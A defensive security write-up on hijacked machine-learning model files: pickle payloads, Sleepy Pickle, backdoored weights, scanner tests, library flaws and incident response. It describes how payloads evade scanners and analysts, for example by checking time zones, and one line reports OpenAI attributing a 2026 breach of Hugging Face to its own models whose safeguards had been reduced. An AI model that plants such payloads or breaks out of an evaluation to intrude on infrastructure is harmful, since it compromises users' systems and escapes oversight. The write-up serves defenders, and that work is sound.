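For an attack to succeed, somebody has to load the malicious file with settings that let the payload run, on a machine where it can do something useful to the attacker. Most of the known uploads have no confirmed victim. The claim that these attacks are the easiest to perform is therefore well supported for making the file, but not for using it to break into a particular company.

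### What a detector has to find

Attacks on models differ in the evidence they leave, both in the file and on the machine that loads it.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Evidence in the file | Evidence after loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell in a pickle | A ready-made payload and a tool to insert it | A function call that doesn't belong in a model | A command shell and a connection to the attacker's server |
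| Sleepy Pickle | The same, plus code that alters the model | A function call that doesn't belong in a model | Changes to the model in memory, and its altered answers |
| Poisoned chat template | A few lines of template code | Readable instructions in the template | Odd answers, or commands that an agent runs |
| Backdoor in the weights | Training data, a graphics card and some knowledge of training | Only numbers | Wrong answers when the trigger appears |

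An ordinary pickle payload is the easiest of these to detect. The pickle has to identify the function it calls, and the attacker's code is often stored beside it as readable text. Trail of Bits notes that simple file scanning can find such code with a few rules that look for large pieces of Python. A reverse shell or stager also has to contact a server, and a company can see that connection in its network records. An attacker can encode the text or send data through a site the company already uses, but the function call has to stay in the file.

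Sleepy Pickle also needs that call, but leaves much less evidence after loading. For the demonstration with the false claim about bleach, Trail of Bits adapted ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. The payload can add less than 0.1% to the size of the pickle file. It changes the weights only in memory, so comparing the stored weights with the original would reveal nothing. The payload also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so an analyst in a time zone it didn't target would have seen a normal model.

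Trail of Bits points out that any pickle loaded in the same program as a model can alter that model. A scanner that checks only the weights file could therefore miss a malicious pickle in another file.

A backdoor in the weights leaves no function call, script or connection to look for. Mada's trigger was the general appearance of kernel code, such as its file paths and style, rather than a secret word. A tester who never tried Linux code would have seen only correct answers. Mada proposes checking a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, for signs that it is about to misbehave, but this is still a research problem. Pickle files are easier to inspect because Python comes with a module that lists their opcodes.

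*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* argues that malicious models are hard to detect because model files are complex and opaque. This is true of weights, but a pickle is a list of instructions that anyone can print. The article also describes malicious models that learn to recognise and avoid security tools, but offers no measurements to support this. The payloads in the known cases are conventional programs. The password stealer in the fake OpenAI release, for example, checked for analysts, but its author had written that check in advance. The article's sample of a malicious pickle wouldn't work because it stores a command as plain text, so loading the file would only return that text.

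### How scanners decide

A static scanner finds the pickle in a model file, disassembles it into opcodes, and then checks whether the functions the pickle calls are acceptable. Scanners differ mainly in how they do this check.

ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, uses a denylist. It flags any file that refers to a function known to be dangerous and lets everything else through. Python and its machine-learning libraries contain many thousands of functions, and an attacker needs only one useful function that isn't on the list.

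Fickling uses an allowlist, which by default permits only a few of Python's built-in types, according to Qin and colleagues. A list this short rejects most attacks, but it also rejects most legitimate models, since they need functions from PyTorch and other libraries. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a list of dangerous functions with a list of safe ones.

All three tools judge a function mainly by its name, which often isn't enough to tell whether it is being misused. For example, attackers can misuse Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, but models from the popular YOLO family of image-recognition software can't be rebuilt without it. Qin and colleagues checked by hand the 21 popular files in their study that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They found nothing malicious, and most of the files were YOLO models.

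Antivirus programs such as ClamAV rely largely on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. A signature can match a stager that an attack framework has produced many times. It is less useful against a short script that the attacker has just written, or against a known payload in a new encoding.

A learned classifier works out its own rules from examples. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, describe one that considers only how common each opcode is in a file:

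```
share of an opcode = number of times it occurs / number of all opcodes
```

The pickle that printed "hello" has six different opcodes, each used once, so each has a share of one-sixth. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classifies the file as malicious or harmless based on these shares. Replacing one dangerous function with another wouldn't help the attacker, because the classifier doesn't use function names.

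Detection based on opcode shares may be weaker against a payload inside a large, genuine model. If a pickle has 3,000 opcodes, a malicious call that adds five more makes up less than 0.2% of the total and hardly changes the shares. Ohayon and colleagues do not study attacks that deliberately manipulate the shares, which they leave to later research.

DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues that imitates the pickle machine, also considers what a function is used for. It removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they make sense for rebuilding a model. This takes about four seconds per file, while the older scanners take about a fifth of a second. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model. It missed 24 of 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

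Another approach is to load the model in isolation and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which records a model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Encoding or compressing a payload doesn't help the attacker, because the payload has to decode itself before it can act.

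Unlike a static scanner, ModelShield can only detect a payload that acts during the test. It relies on a Linux monitoring feature, so it would probably have detected little from the Windows stagers of 2022, whose scripts fail on other systems.

### Five antivirus products and a reverse shell

Many companies already have antivirus software and may expect it to check model files too. Protect AI's *Model Files are Invisible Viruses* describes a small test of this. The testers made four versions of a simple model:

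- a clean copy
- a copy with a plain Python reverse shell
- a copy with the same shell in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits
- a copy with a shell that connects to Metasploit, using that framework's well-known Meterpreter implant

Microsoft Defender and Bitdefender missed the plain reverse shell, even though the testers had added the word "meterpreter" to it as a hint. AVG and Avast, which have the same owner and are nearly identical, caught it. None of the antivirus products detected the Base64 version, and Malwarebytes also missed the Meterpreter file. Gmail delivered the Meterpreter file to the inbox with a note that it had scanned the attachment. ModelScan flagged all three malicious files.

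The test is undated and very small, and Protect AI sells a competing product. It also covers only scans of stored files. Antivirus products can watch running programs as well, so they might have stopped a shell once it started. Still, the result agrees with HiddenLayer's experience in 2023, when no engine on VirusTotal flagged either of two unhidden reverse shells.

Ohayon and colleagues tested antivirus tools on more files. ClamAV caught 3.8% of the 79 malicious pickles in their collection. VirusTotal recognised 7.7%, but the researchers only looked up each file's hash, so it could report only files that somebody had submitted before. An attacker can give a file a new hash by changing a single byte. Uploading the files for a fresh scan might have detected more of them.

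### What the scanner tests measured

Three research groups compared scanners designed for models and got very different results. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of malicious files that the tool missed, followed by the percentage of harmless files that it flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 harmless | Ohayon and colleagues: 79 malicious, 648 harmless | Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 harmless |
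|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 10.7% / 6.3% | 0% / 100% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| Picklescan | not tested | 2.5% / 100% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling | not tested | 42.9% / 14.3% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% / 37.7% | not tested | not tested |
| PickleBall | 0% / 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| SafePickle | not tested | 12.5% / 3.1% | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 0% / 0.7% |

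ModelScan's measured false alarm rate depends heavily on how it is tested. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file, while the other two groups put its false alarms at around 5 or 6%. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged if ModelScan reported any issue, which may explain part of the difference.

The choice of test files also affects how well scanners score. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues used, so attacks that scanners tend to miss were probably underrepresented. Of the 959 harmless files that Qin and colleagues used, 706 were ones that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had wrongly labelled unsafe. This made the set unusually difficult, so scanners may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary files.

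Qin and colleagues also calculated their rates only from files that a scanner finished scanning. The three older scanners all failed to read seven of the 92 malicious files, so Picklescan's 0% miss rate does not mean it detected all 92.

PickleBall is a loader rather than a scanner. It analyses the source code of the library used to make a model to determine which functions a genuine model of that type needs, then permits only those functions while the model loads. It blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader. Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 36 belonged to one version of YOLO.

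Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that dedicated attackers can get around both pickle scanners and restricted loaders. The later tests support this for scanners, but neither of the two restricted loaders let any payload run. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they knew of no attack that had done so.

SafePickle's result comes from a small sample. The percentages are consistent with a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which the classifier caught 14 of the malicious files and raised four false alarms. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, of 90% for SafePickle and at most 63% for the existing tools. But the 90% appears to be an average of separate scores for malicious and harmless files, while the other tools' scores cover only the malicious ones. On the same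 basis, SafePickle would score about 82%, which is still higher than the other tools but by a smaller margin.

The classifier also did worse on files from another collection, apparently because it had partly learned features specific to the collection it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on their own data and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Picklescan caught 97% of the same malicious files and flagged about 7% of the harmless ones.

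ModelShield, by contrast, raised no false alarms on PickleBall's files but missed some of the malicious ones. Ali and Case explain that these payloads never ran or did nothing harmful during the test. It is reasonable for a tool that reports harmful actions not to flag such files, but a payload that does nothing on the test machine may still work on another.

### Scanner flaws disclosed in 2025

Researchers disclosed many scanner flaws in 2025 besides the broken pickles in the nullifAI case. Kellas and colleagues made two test models that each got past two leading scanners, and reported the weaknesses privately before publishing. Liu and colleagues published a larger collection of attacks, several of which worked because the scanner and the machine-learning library looked for the pickle in different places.

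Picklescan's developers fixed its handling of broken pickles and several unusual archives, but other flaws remained open for longer. In Qin and colleagues' 2026 test, seven files evaded the latest versions of all three scanners, and all seven came from Liu's collection. Ali and Case tested 29 published ways of evading scanners and found that no existing scanner caught them all. ModelShield caught all 29, which suggests that watching a program's behaviour is a useful addition to static scanning.

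Publication probably helps attackers too, at least until the developers respond. An attacker can test a malicious file on the free scanners before uploading it, and change it until the scanners find nothing.

### How rare malicious models are

ModelShield also provides one of the better estimates of how common hijacked models are. Ali and Case ran it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and on 40,000 from two other sites. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 there. Only two, or one in 52,500 of the Hugging Face models, contained what the researchers call real-world malware.

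These rates are close to JFrog's, which were about one malicious upload in 2,800 (2026 figures) and one truly dangerous upload in 44,000 (2024 figures). The agreement is encouraging because JFrog used a different method, but both counts leave out whatever the tools missed.

ModelScan detected 29% of the 41 malicious models, Picklescan 56% and Fickling 80%. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious model it missed.

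One of the two serious cases was a reverse shell that had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield found it. This was probably the fake Qwen2 model from March, which also had 108 downloads when an analyst found it three days after the first changes to its repository. If so, that case now has a second account, unless the analyst co-wrote the paper.

Düzgün's scan in November found an even lower rate among GGUF files. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files and that five of those were malicious, about one in 45,000.

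### Why most alerts would be false

When attacks are this rare, even an accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless files. Suppose a scanner catches all five malicious repositories and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

```
harmless repositories     226,310 − 5 = 226,305
false alarms              226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226
share of alerts that are real     5 / (5 + 226) ≈ 2.2%
```

An analyst would have to reject about 45 harmless repositories for each malicious one. The result changes quickly with the false-alarm rate:

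| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 69% |

Of the static scanners in the three tests that missed few attacks, DITTO had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 0.7%. DITTO scans pickle files, not GGUF files, but a GGUF scanner with the same rate would produce about 1,580 false alarms here.

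A hub could handle 226 alerts, which would take one person about a week at ten minutes each. Pickles are a much bigger problem because there are more of them and the scanners are less precise. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in half a year. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,300 alerts, but the 28.7% rate that Qin and colleagues measured for Picklescan would produce more than 370,000. The real number would probably be lower, because Qin and colleagues' test files were harder to classify than average, but even a tenth of that would be too many to review by hand.

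If nearly every warning turns out to be false, users have good reason to ignore the next one, even though it may be real.

Assuming that a scanner "catches all five" is also generous, because five is only the number that Düzgün found. The scan looked for poisoned templates and for hidden data that model-running software never reads, and would not have detected a backdoor in the weights. It covered public repositories on one site on one day, so it missed private models, copies hosted elsewhere (such as the one KIberblick found on Ollama) and anything Hugging Face had already removed (such as the ARTEX agent's repositories). The rate of one in 45,000 applies only to GGUF files, so it is weak evidence about pickles or Python scripts.

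### Who can detect them, and when

An analyst who already suspects a particular pickle file can usually detect the attack easily. Listing the file's opcodes shows which functions it calls, and an image classifier does not need a command that opens a shell. Encoded text or an unusual archive adds some work. A backdoor in the weights contains no comparable instructions for the analyst to read, so the claim that hijacked models are the easiest attacks to detect is fair when the file is already under suspicion.

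A user who relies on antivirus software, or on the absence of a warning on Hugging Face, is much less protected. In the tests, ordinary antivirus products missed most malicious pickles, and scanners designed for models still had gaps that an attacker could look for in advance.

A company can use a much stricter scanner than a hub can, and treat every failed scan as an alarm, because it handles far fewer models. If it adopts 50 new models a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one false alarm in about 20 years. Even a rate of 28.7% would produce only about 14 a year, and the company could inspect those files or choose other models.

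Hugging Face removed the ARTEX agent's models on the day they appeared, but the two nullifAI models seem to have stayed up for more than eight months. A scanner that recognises a file after a month doesn't protect someone who loaded it on the first day. A reverse shell or a miner may still be running by then, and a company can find it from its network traffic or graphics card use. A password stealer may have finished within minutes, so the company has to work out which passwords it took.

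## How to load a model without running its payload

Even a good scanner misses some payloads, so a careful team also takes other precautions. It chooses a file format that cannot hold executable code, restricts which functions the loading program can call, checks where the files came from, and loads anything new on an isolated machine. It needs all of these because flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 let models run code even when the weights and settings were supposed to be safe.

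### A format that cannot hold instructions

The simplest defence is to load the weights from a safetensors file. The file starts with a number that gives the length of its header. The header is text in JSON, a common format for structured data, and everything after it is tensor data. For a tiny network with one layer, the header might be:

```
{
  "layer.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]},
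  "layer.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2],    "data_offsets": [24, 32]}
}
```

"F32" means each number takes up 32 bits, or four bytes. The weights form a table of two rows and three columns, so they need 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes, which the header places at the start of the data. The two biases take up the next 8 bytes. To load the model, the library copies these bytes into two tensors. Unlike a pickle, the header has no instruction for calling a function.

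The library can also check that each tensor's size matches its offsets, that each tensor starts where the previous one ends, and that the last one ends where the file ends.

In March 2023, two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week auditing the safetensors library for EleutherAI, an AI research group. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes ten problems, none of high severity. No flaw in the loader let a file run code, but the loader accepted extra data after the last tensor. One file could therefore be both a valid safetensors model and a valid Keras model, and two programs could load different models from it. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject extra data.

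The auditors also found that JSON readers handle a header with two entries of the same name differently. Hugging Face's library rejects it, while others silently keep the first or the last entry. A team should therefore load these files with Hugging Face's library, not a third-party reader.

If a publisher offers both safetensors and pickle files, the team should download only the safetensors copy so that no program can fall back on the pickle. Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights or against Python files elsewhere in the repository.

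### Converting an old file

Some models exist only as pickle files. To convert one, a program has to load the pickle, take out the tensors and write them to a new file. If the pickle contains a payload, it can run during loading.

Dahlgren and colleagues warned in 2023 that Hugging Face's conversion script called `torch.load` without restrictions, which could have let an attacker run code on the hub if the hub used the script. The auditors did not know whether it did. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt to the script, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved.

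In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described an attack on the site's public conversion service, which ran the same script in a container. The script displayed its warning only when someone started it from the command line. Users of the service entered the name of any public repository with a suitable PyTorch file, including other people's. The service converted the model, and an official account called SFconvertbot then proposed the new file to the repository's owner.

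The researchers submitted an altered copy of AlexNet, and their code ran inside the service. The service was supposed to reject a conversion if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, but the payload ran before this check and disabled it.

According to the service's code, the bot's access token was in the container's environment variables, where a payload could read it. The researchers confirmed with a test request that the container could also contact outside servers. An attacker could therefore probably have stolen the token and used it to propose altered models to any repository on the site under the bot's name. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token, so nobody has demonstrated the whole attack.

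HiddenLayer also argued that one hijacked model could have tampered with every model converted after it. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers tested it on their own imitation of the service, where code planted through one request was still active after they refreshed the page.

Many model owners trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Google had accepted the bot's change to an image model that had been downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and reported no actual attacks through the service.

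A team that converts a file itself should do so on a machine with no credentials or network connection, copy out only the safetensors file, and then delete the machine. A payload could still alter the weights before the program saves them. The team can usually detect this on another machine by unpacking the original archive and comparing its tensor data with the new file. Neither file has to be loaded, because PyTorch keeps the tensor data outside the pickle. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since some tensors share storage or arrange it differently.

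### Restricting the loader

If a team has to load a pickle directly, it should use PyTorch's `weights_only` mode. In this mode, `torch.load` uses a restricted version of the pickle machine that checks every function or class named in the file against an allowlist. A pickle that named Python's `print` function would cause an error at the GLOBAL opcode, before REDUCE could call the function.

PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced a loading mode that allowed only basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with tensors and a few related PyTorch types. The mode was off by default, though an administrator could force it on with an environment variable. According to PyTorch, it has been on by default since version 2.6, unless the program supplies its own pickle module.

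A program can still turn the mode off. Bandit, a free code checker, has a rule called *B614* that finds unsafe calls to `torch.load`. A team can run Bandit on its own code and on the less familiar libraries it installs.

When the restricted loader finds a name that isn't on its list, the error message explains that the user can still load the file by turning the mode off or adding the name to the list, as PyTorch's documentation shows. The message warns against doing either unless the user trusts the source, but a user in a hurry may just copy the suggested setting. If the model is unfamiliar, the team should stop and read the pickle with `pickletools`. Most of these errors will be harmless, since the loader also blocks many legitimate models.

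Adding one name is safer than turning the mode off, but the team needs to know what a pickle can do with that name. According to PyTorch, a pickle may then call the added function, or create objects of the added class and set their contents. A function that only rebuilds a tensor is reasonable to add, but one that fetches other functions by name could undo the protection. PyTorch also lets a program add a name temporarily, which is better than permitting it for every later file.

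PyTorch's `weights_only=True` mode has had serious flaws. Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious model could run code even with the mode on, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, but users of earlier versions were exposed even if they had followed PyTorch's advice to turn the mode on.

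Zhou found a second flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted loader did not check some opcodes and sizes properly, so a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks using the flaw in January 2026, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026).

ThreatRoundup's advice to use PyTorch 2.6 or later is therefore out of date, and teams should require at least 2.10. They should also check the version their operating system supplies, because Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists a package based on PyTorch 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

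### Checking where the files came from

A team should find a model through a link on the publisher's website, not by searching the hub, where someone else may have registered a similar name. It should then specify the version by its commit identifier, a long code that refers to one state of the repository.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) gives a further reason to do this. When a program loaded a model with Diffusers, the library first fetched the repository's settings and checked whether they specified custom code to run. It then fetched everything else in a separate request. If the program hadn't specified a version, each request returned the newest one, so the files the library loaded could differ from the ones it had checked.

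The researchers found a similar weakness in Transformers. After a user had agreed to run a repository's code, some loading routes looked up the newest version again before fetching the Python files. The library printed a warning if the files had changed but ran them anyway.

Somebody on the team also has to read any Python files the model needs. If nobody can, the team should choose a model that the library supports without extra code.

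The team can then keep the approved copies and their hashes in an internal store for its servers to use. A digital signature is useful if the team already knows whose signature to expect. None of these checks would detect a payload that an attacker added to a model through the real publisher's account, because the name and signature could both be genuine.

### Isolating the first load

A team should first load a new model on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing, has no outbound network access, and will not be used again.

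The team should remove saved passwords, secrets in environment variables and any Kubernetes token. The program in the ARTEX agent's fake Llama model read environment variables and looked for a Kubernetes token, which Kubernetes puts into containers by default. Rented cloud machines can often request temporary credentials from an internal address, so the team should block that address too.

In Hugging Face's July 2026 breach, as Zaban and Shani summarise it, a malicious dataset ran code on one worker machine. The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation.

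Loading a model from disk does not require a network connection, so the team can download the files on one machine and copy them to the isolated one. The firewall should be outside the isolated machine, because a payload with enough rights could change the machine's own firewall rules. An offline setting in a machine-learning library does not replace the firewall, because it controls only that library.

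Blocking outbound traffic doesn't prevent the payload from starting, but most payloads fail at a later step:

| Payload | What it can still do | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell | Start and try to connect | The connection never opens, so the attacker cannot type commands |
| Stager | Start and request the larger program | The implant never arrives |
| Implant stored in the model | Start and run any built-in actions | It receives no orders and sends nothing out |
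| Password stealer stored in the model | Collect whatever is on the machine | It cannot send the data |
| Ransomware stored in the weights | Encrypt the files it can reach | Possibly nothing |

The block has to cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic, because implants such as Sliver's can communicate through DNS.

Some servers have to download models directly from a hub. To block only uploads, as ThreatRoundup recommends, the team needs a proxy that can decrypt the traffic and tell uploads from downloads. Blocking uploads also wouldn't stop a stager that fetches its implant from the hub, as one did in the Rapid7 case. Downloading models on one machine and loading them on another avoids both problems.

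A virtual machine is better than a container for this work, because containers share the host's kernel. Some versions of the cryptominer that Pluto Security found included a script for escaping from a container. The team should delete the virtual machine after each test, so that a payload from one model cannot affect the next test.

A blocked connection can also be a sign of malware, because few legitimate models need to contact a server while loading from disk. Libraries sometimes check for updates or report usage, so the team should first record which connections a normal load attempts.

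A test that reveals nothing suspicious does not prove that a model is safe, because some payloads, such as Sleepy Pickle, act only under certain conditions. The team should therefore move only the converted weights to production and also restrict the production servers. Mascellino quotes Jeremy Powell, the security chief at Sumo Logic, who recommends controlling outbound traffic, separating networks and managing credentials. Crystal Morin of Sysdig adds that unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure, not a perimeter defence, exposed the July intrusion.

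### Why safe weights are not enough

Many libraries need more than weights to rebuild a model, so they store its design and settings as metadata. In January 2026, Unit 42 described how attackers could use this metadata to run code in three libraries: NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

All three passed the metadata to Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. Hydra reads the name of a Python class and a set of arguments, and creates the object they describe. But it also accepts the name of an ordinary function, so an attacker could name one that runs text as code, as they could in a pickle file.

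Uni2TS and FlexTok load their weights only from safetensors files. FlexTok could also take its settings from the metadata inside such a file. If an attacker added an entry naming a function to that metadata, the safetensors loader would treat it as text, but FlexTok would then pass it to Hydra, which would call the function.

Unit 42 had found no malicious models using these flaws by December 2025, but more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format, and NeMo's flaw had probably existed since 2020. All three libraries now use allowlists. Hydra's developers added a denylist, which they document as not exhaustive and Unit 42 considers easy to evade.

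Researchers also found flaws in Hugging Face's most widely used libraries:

| Library | Flaw | What a malicious model could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | CVE-2025-23304 | Run code through its metadata | 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | CVE-2026-22584 | Run code through its settings | Update of 31 July 2025 |
| FlexTok | No CVE number given | Run code through its settings or metadata | Update of June 2025 |
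| Transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | Run code despite `trust_remote_code=False` | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-5241 | Override the user's refusal to run its code | 5.5.0 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-80047 | Save Python files to disk before the user agrees | None known on 1 September 2026 |
| Diffusers | CVE-2025-14922 | Run code through a checkpoint file | None when published in December 2025 |
| Diffusers | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Run code without the user's agreement | 0.38.0 |

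Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes the first of the Transformers flaws. A setting in a model's configuration could make the library download and run Python code from another repository. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines with the optional kernels package installed.

Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package, so the larger number greatly overstates how many machines were at risk. Servers with graphics cards were more likely to have the package, though, and they are attractive targets. Pluto reports no attack that used the flaw.

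Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto's report, but the public advisory came 81 days later. Until then, the release notes mentioned an unspecified security vulnerability in one line among routine changes. A team that updated only after the advisory would have stayed exposed almost three months longer than necessary. Teams should therefore update these libraries regularly instead of waiting for advisories.

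The other flaws also involved checks that the libraries skipped or ran too late. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns LightGlue, a model type that Transformers supports. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a checkpoint loader that did not properly validate its input.

A team that downloads a model before loading it still needs to isolate the first load, because copying a repository to disk does not make its code trustworthy. Zaban and Shani report that Diffusers could skip its check for custom code when it loaded a model from a local folder. Transformers did the same for one kind of text-generation code until June 2026, when Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* fixed the problem.

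The flaw that saves Python files before the user consents is less serious, because Transformers still asks before running them. But CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) warns that the files stay in a cache even if the user refuses, and that a later load of a trusted model might run them. It recommends inspecting or clearing the cache. The note lists versions up to 5.8.1 as affected, while a machine-readable copy from CERT/CC lists versions up to 5.16.1, so versions between the two may be unsafe.

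Pluto Security concludes that teams should treat loading a model as running code, whatever safety options they have set. Many of these options have failed, so this is sensible advice for any model from an unfamiliar source.

### A server that loaded a hijacked model an hour ago

Suppose a company learns at 15:00 that one of its servers loaded a hijacked PyTorch model at 14:00. The server runs in a container managed by Kubernetes. Its network records show a connection to an unfamiliar address a few seconds after the load.

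The team should immediately disconnect the container from the internet and the internal network but leave it running, because the implant may exist only in memory, as the 2022 stagers did, and a restart would destroy the evidence. If the program is encrypting or deleting files, the team should pause or shut down the machine, because saving the data matters more than keeping the evidence.

If the team deletes the container, Kubernetes will normally replace it, and the new one would load the same model and run the payload again. Before deleting the container, the team should remove the model from the internal store and stop Kubernetes from starting new copies. It should also block the attacker's address for the whole company.

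The team should replace credentials without waiting for the analysis, because a password stealer needs only minutes to steal them. The team should assume the attacker has everything the server could read, and make the changes from a different machine.

| Credential | Where the payload could find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Database passwords and service keys | Environment variables and settings files | Replace them and check for unusual use since 14:00 |
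| Kubernetes token | A file inside the container | Invalidate it and check which other secrets it could read |
| Temporary cloud credentials | The cloud provider's internal address | Revoke the active sessions, which may outlast a password change |
| Hugging Face token | An environment variable or saved file | Revoke it and, if it allowed uploads, check the company's repositories for changes |

The team should first replace credentials that can create others. The attacker may have used them during the hour to add an account or key, which would keep working after the team replaced the old ones. If somebody had loaded the model on their own workstation, the team would also have to end that person's browser sessions.

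Responders should copy the container's memory and disk, save the network records, and keep the original model with its hash, repository name and commit identifier. An analyst can then list the pickle's opcodes on an isolated machine, but the opcodes won't show what the attacker's server sent.

The implant that Rapid7 found was 2.8 MB, so if the server received about that much data from the unfamiliar address, an implant probably arrived. If it received only a few hundred bytes, the download probably failed, though that could be enough traffic for a reverse shell. Logs showing that a firewall blocked every outbound connection would be much more reassuring, but the team would still have to check whether the payload had reached other internal machines.

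The team then has to look for other copies, including in container images and backups. Searching by hash misses other versions from the same repository, so the team should also search download records for the repository and the account that published it. Searching the company's network records for the attacker's address may reveal machines that loaded a version the team hasn't found.

Models made from the hijacked one also need checking. If somebody loaded it, trained it further and saved only the weights, the new file would normally not contain the malicious call, because PyTorch creates a new pickle when it saves. But a malicious Lambda layer in a Keras model could still be carried over, because it is part of the model.

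Once the team has the evidence, it should delete the container and build a new one from a clean image. It should also rebuild the host, unless it has good evidence that the payload never left the container. Before the new container uses any storage that the old one shared with others, the team should check that storage, including the cache of Python files that Transformers keeps.

The team should report the repository to the hub as soon as it has saved its own copy. Once the hub disables the repository, an analyst may not be able to download the file again.
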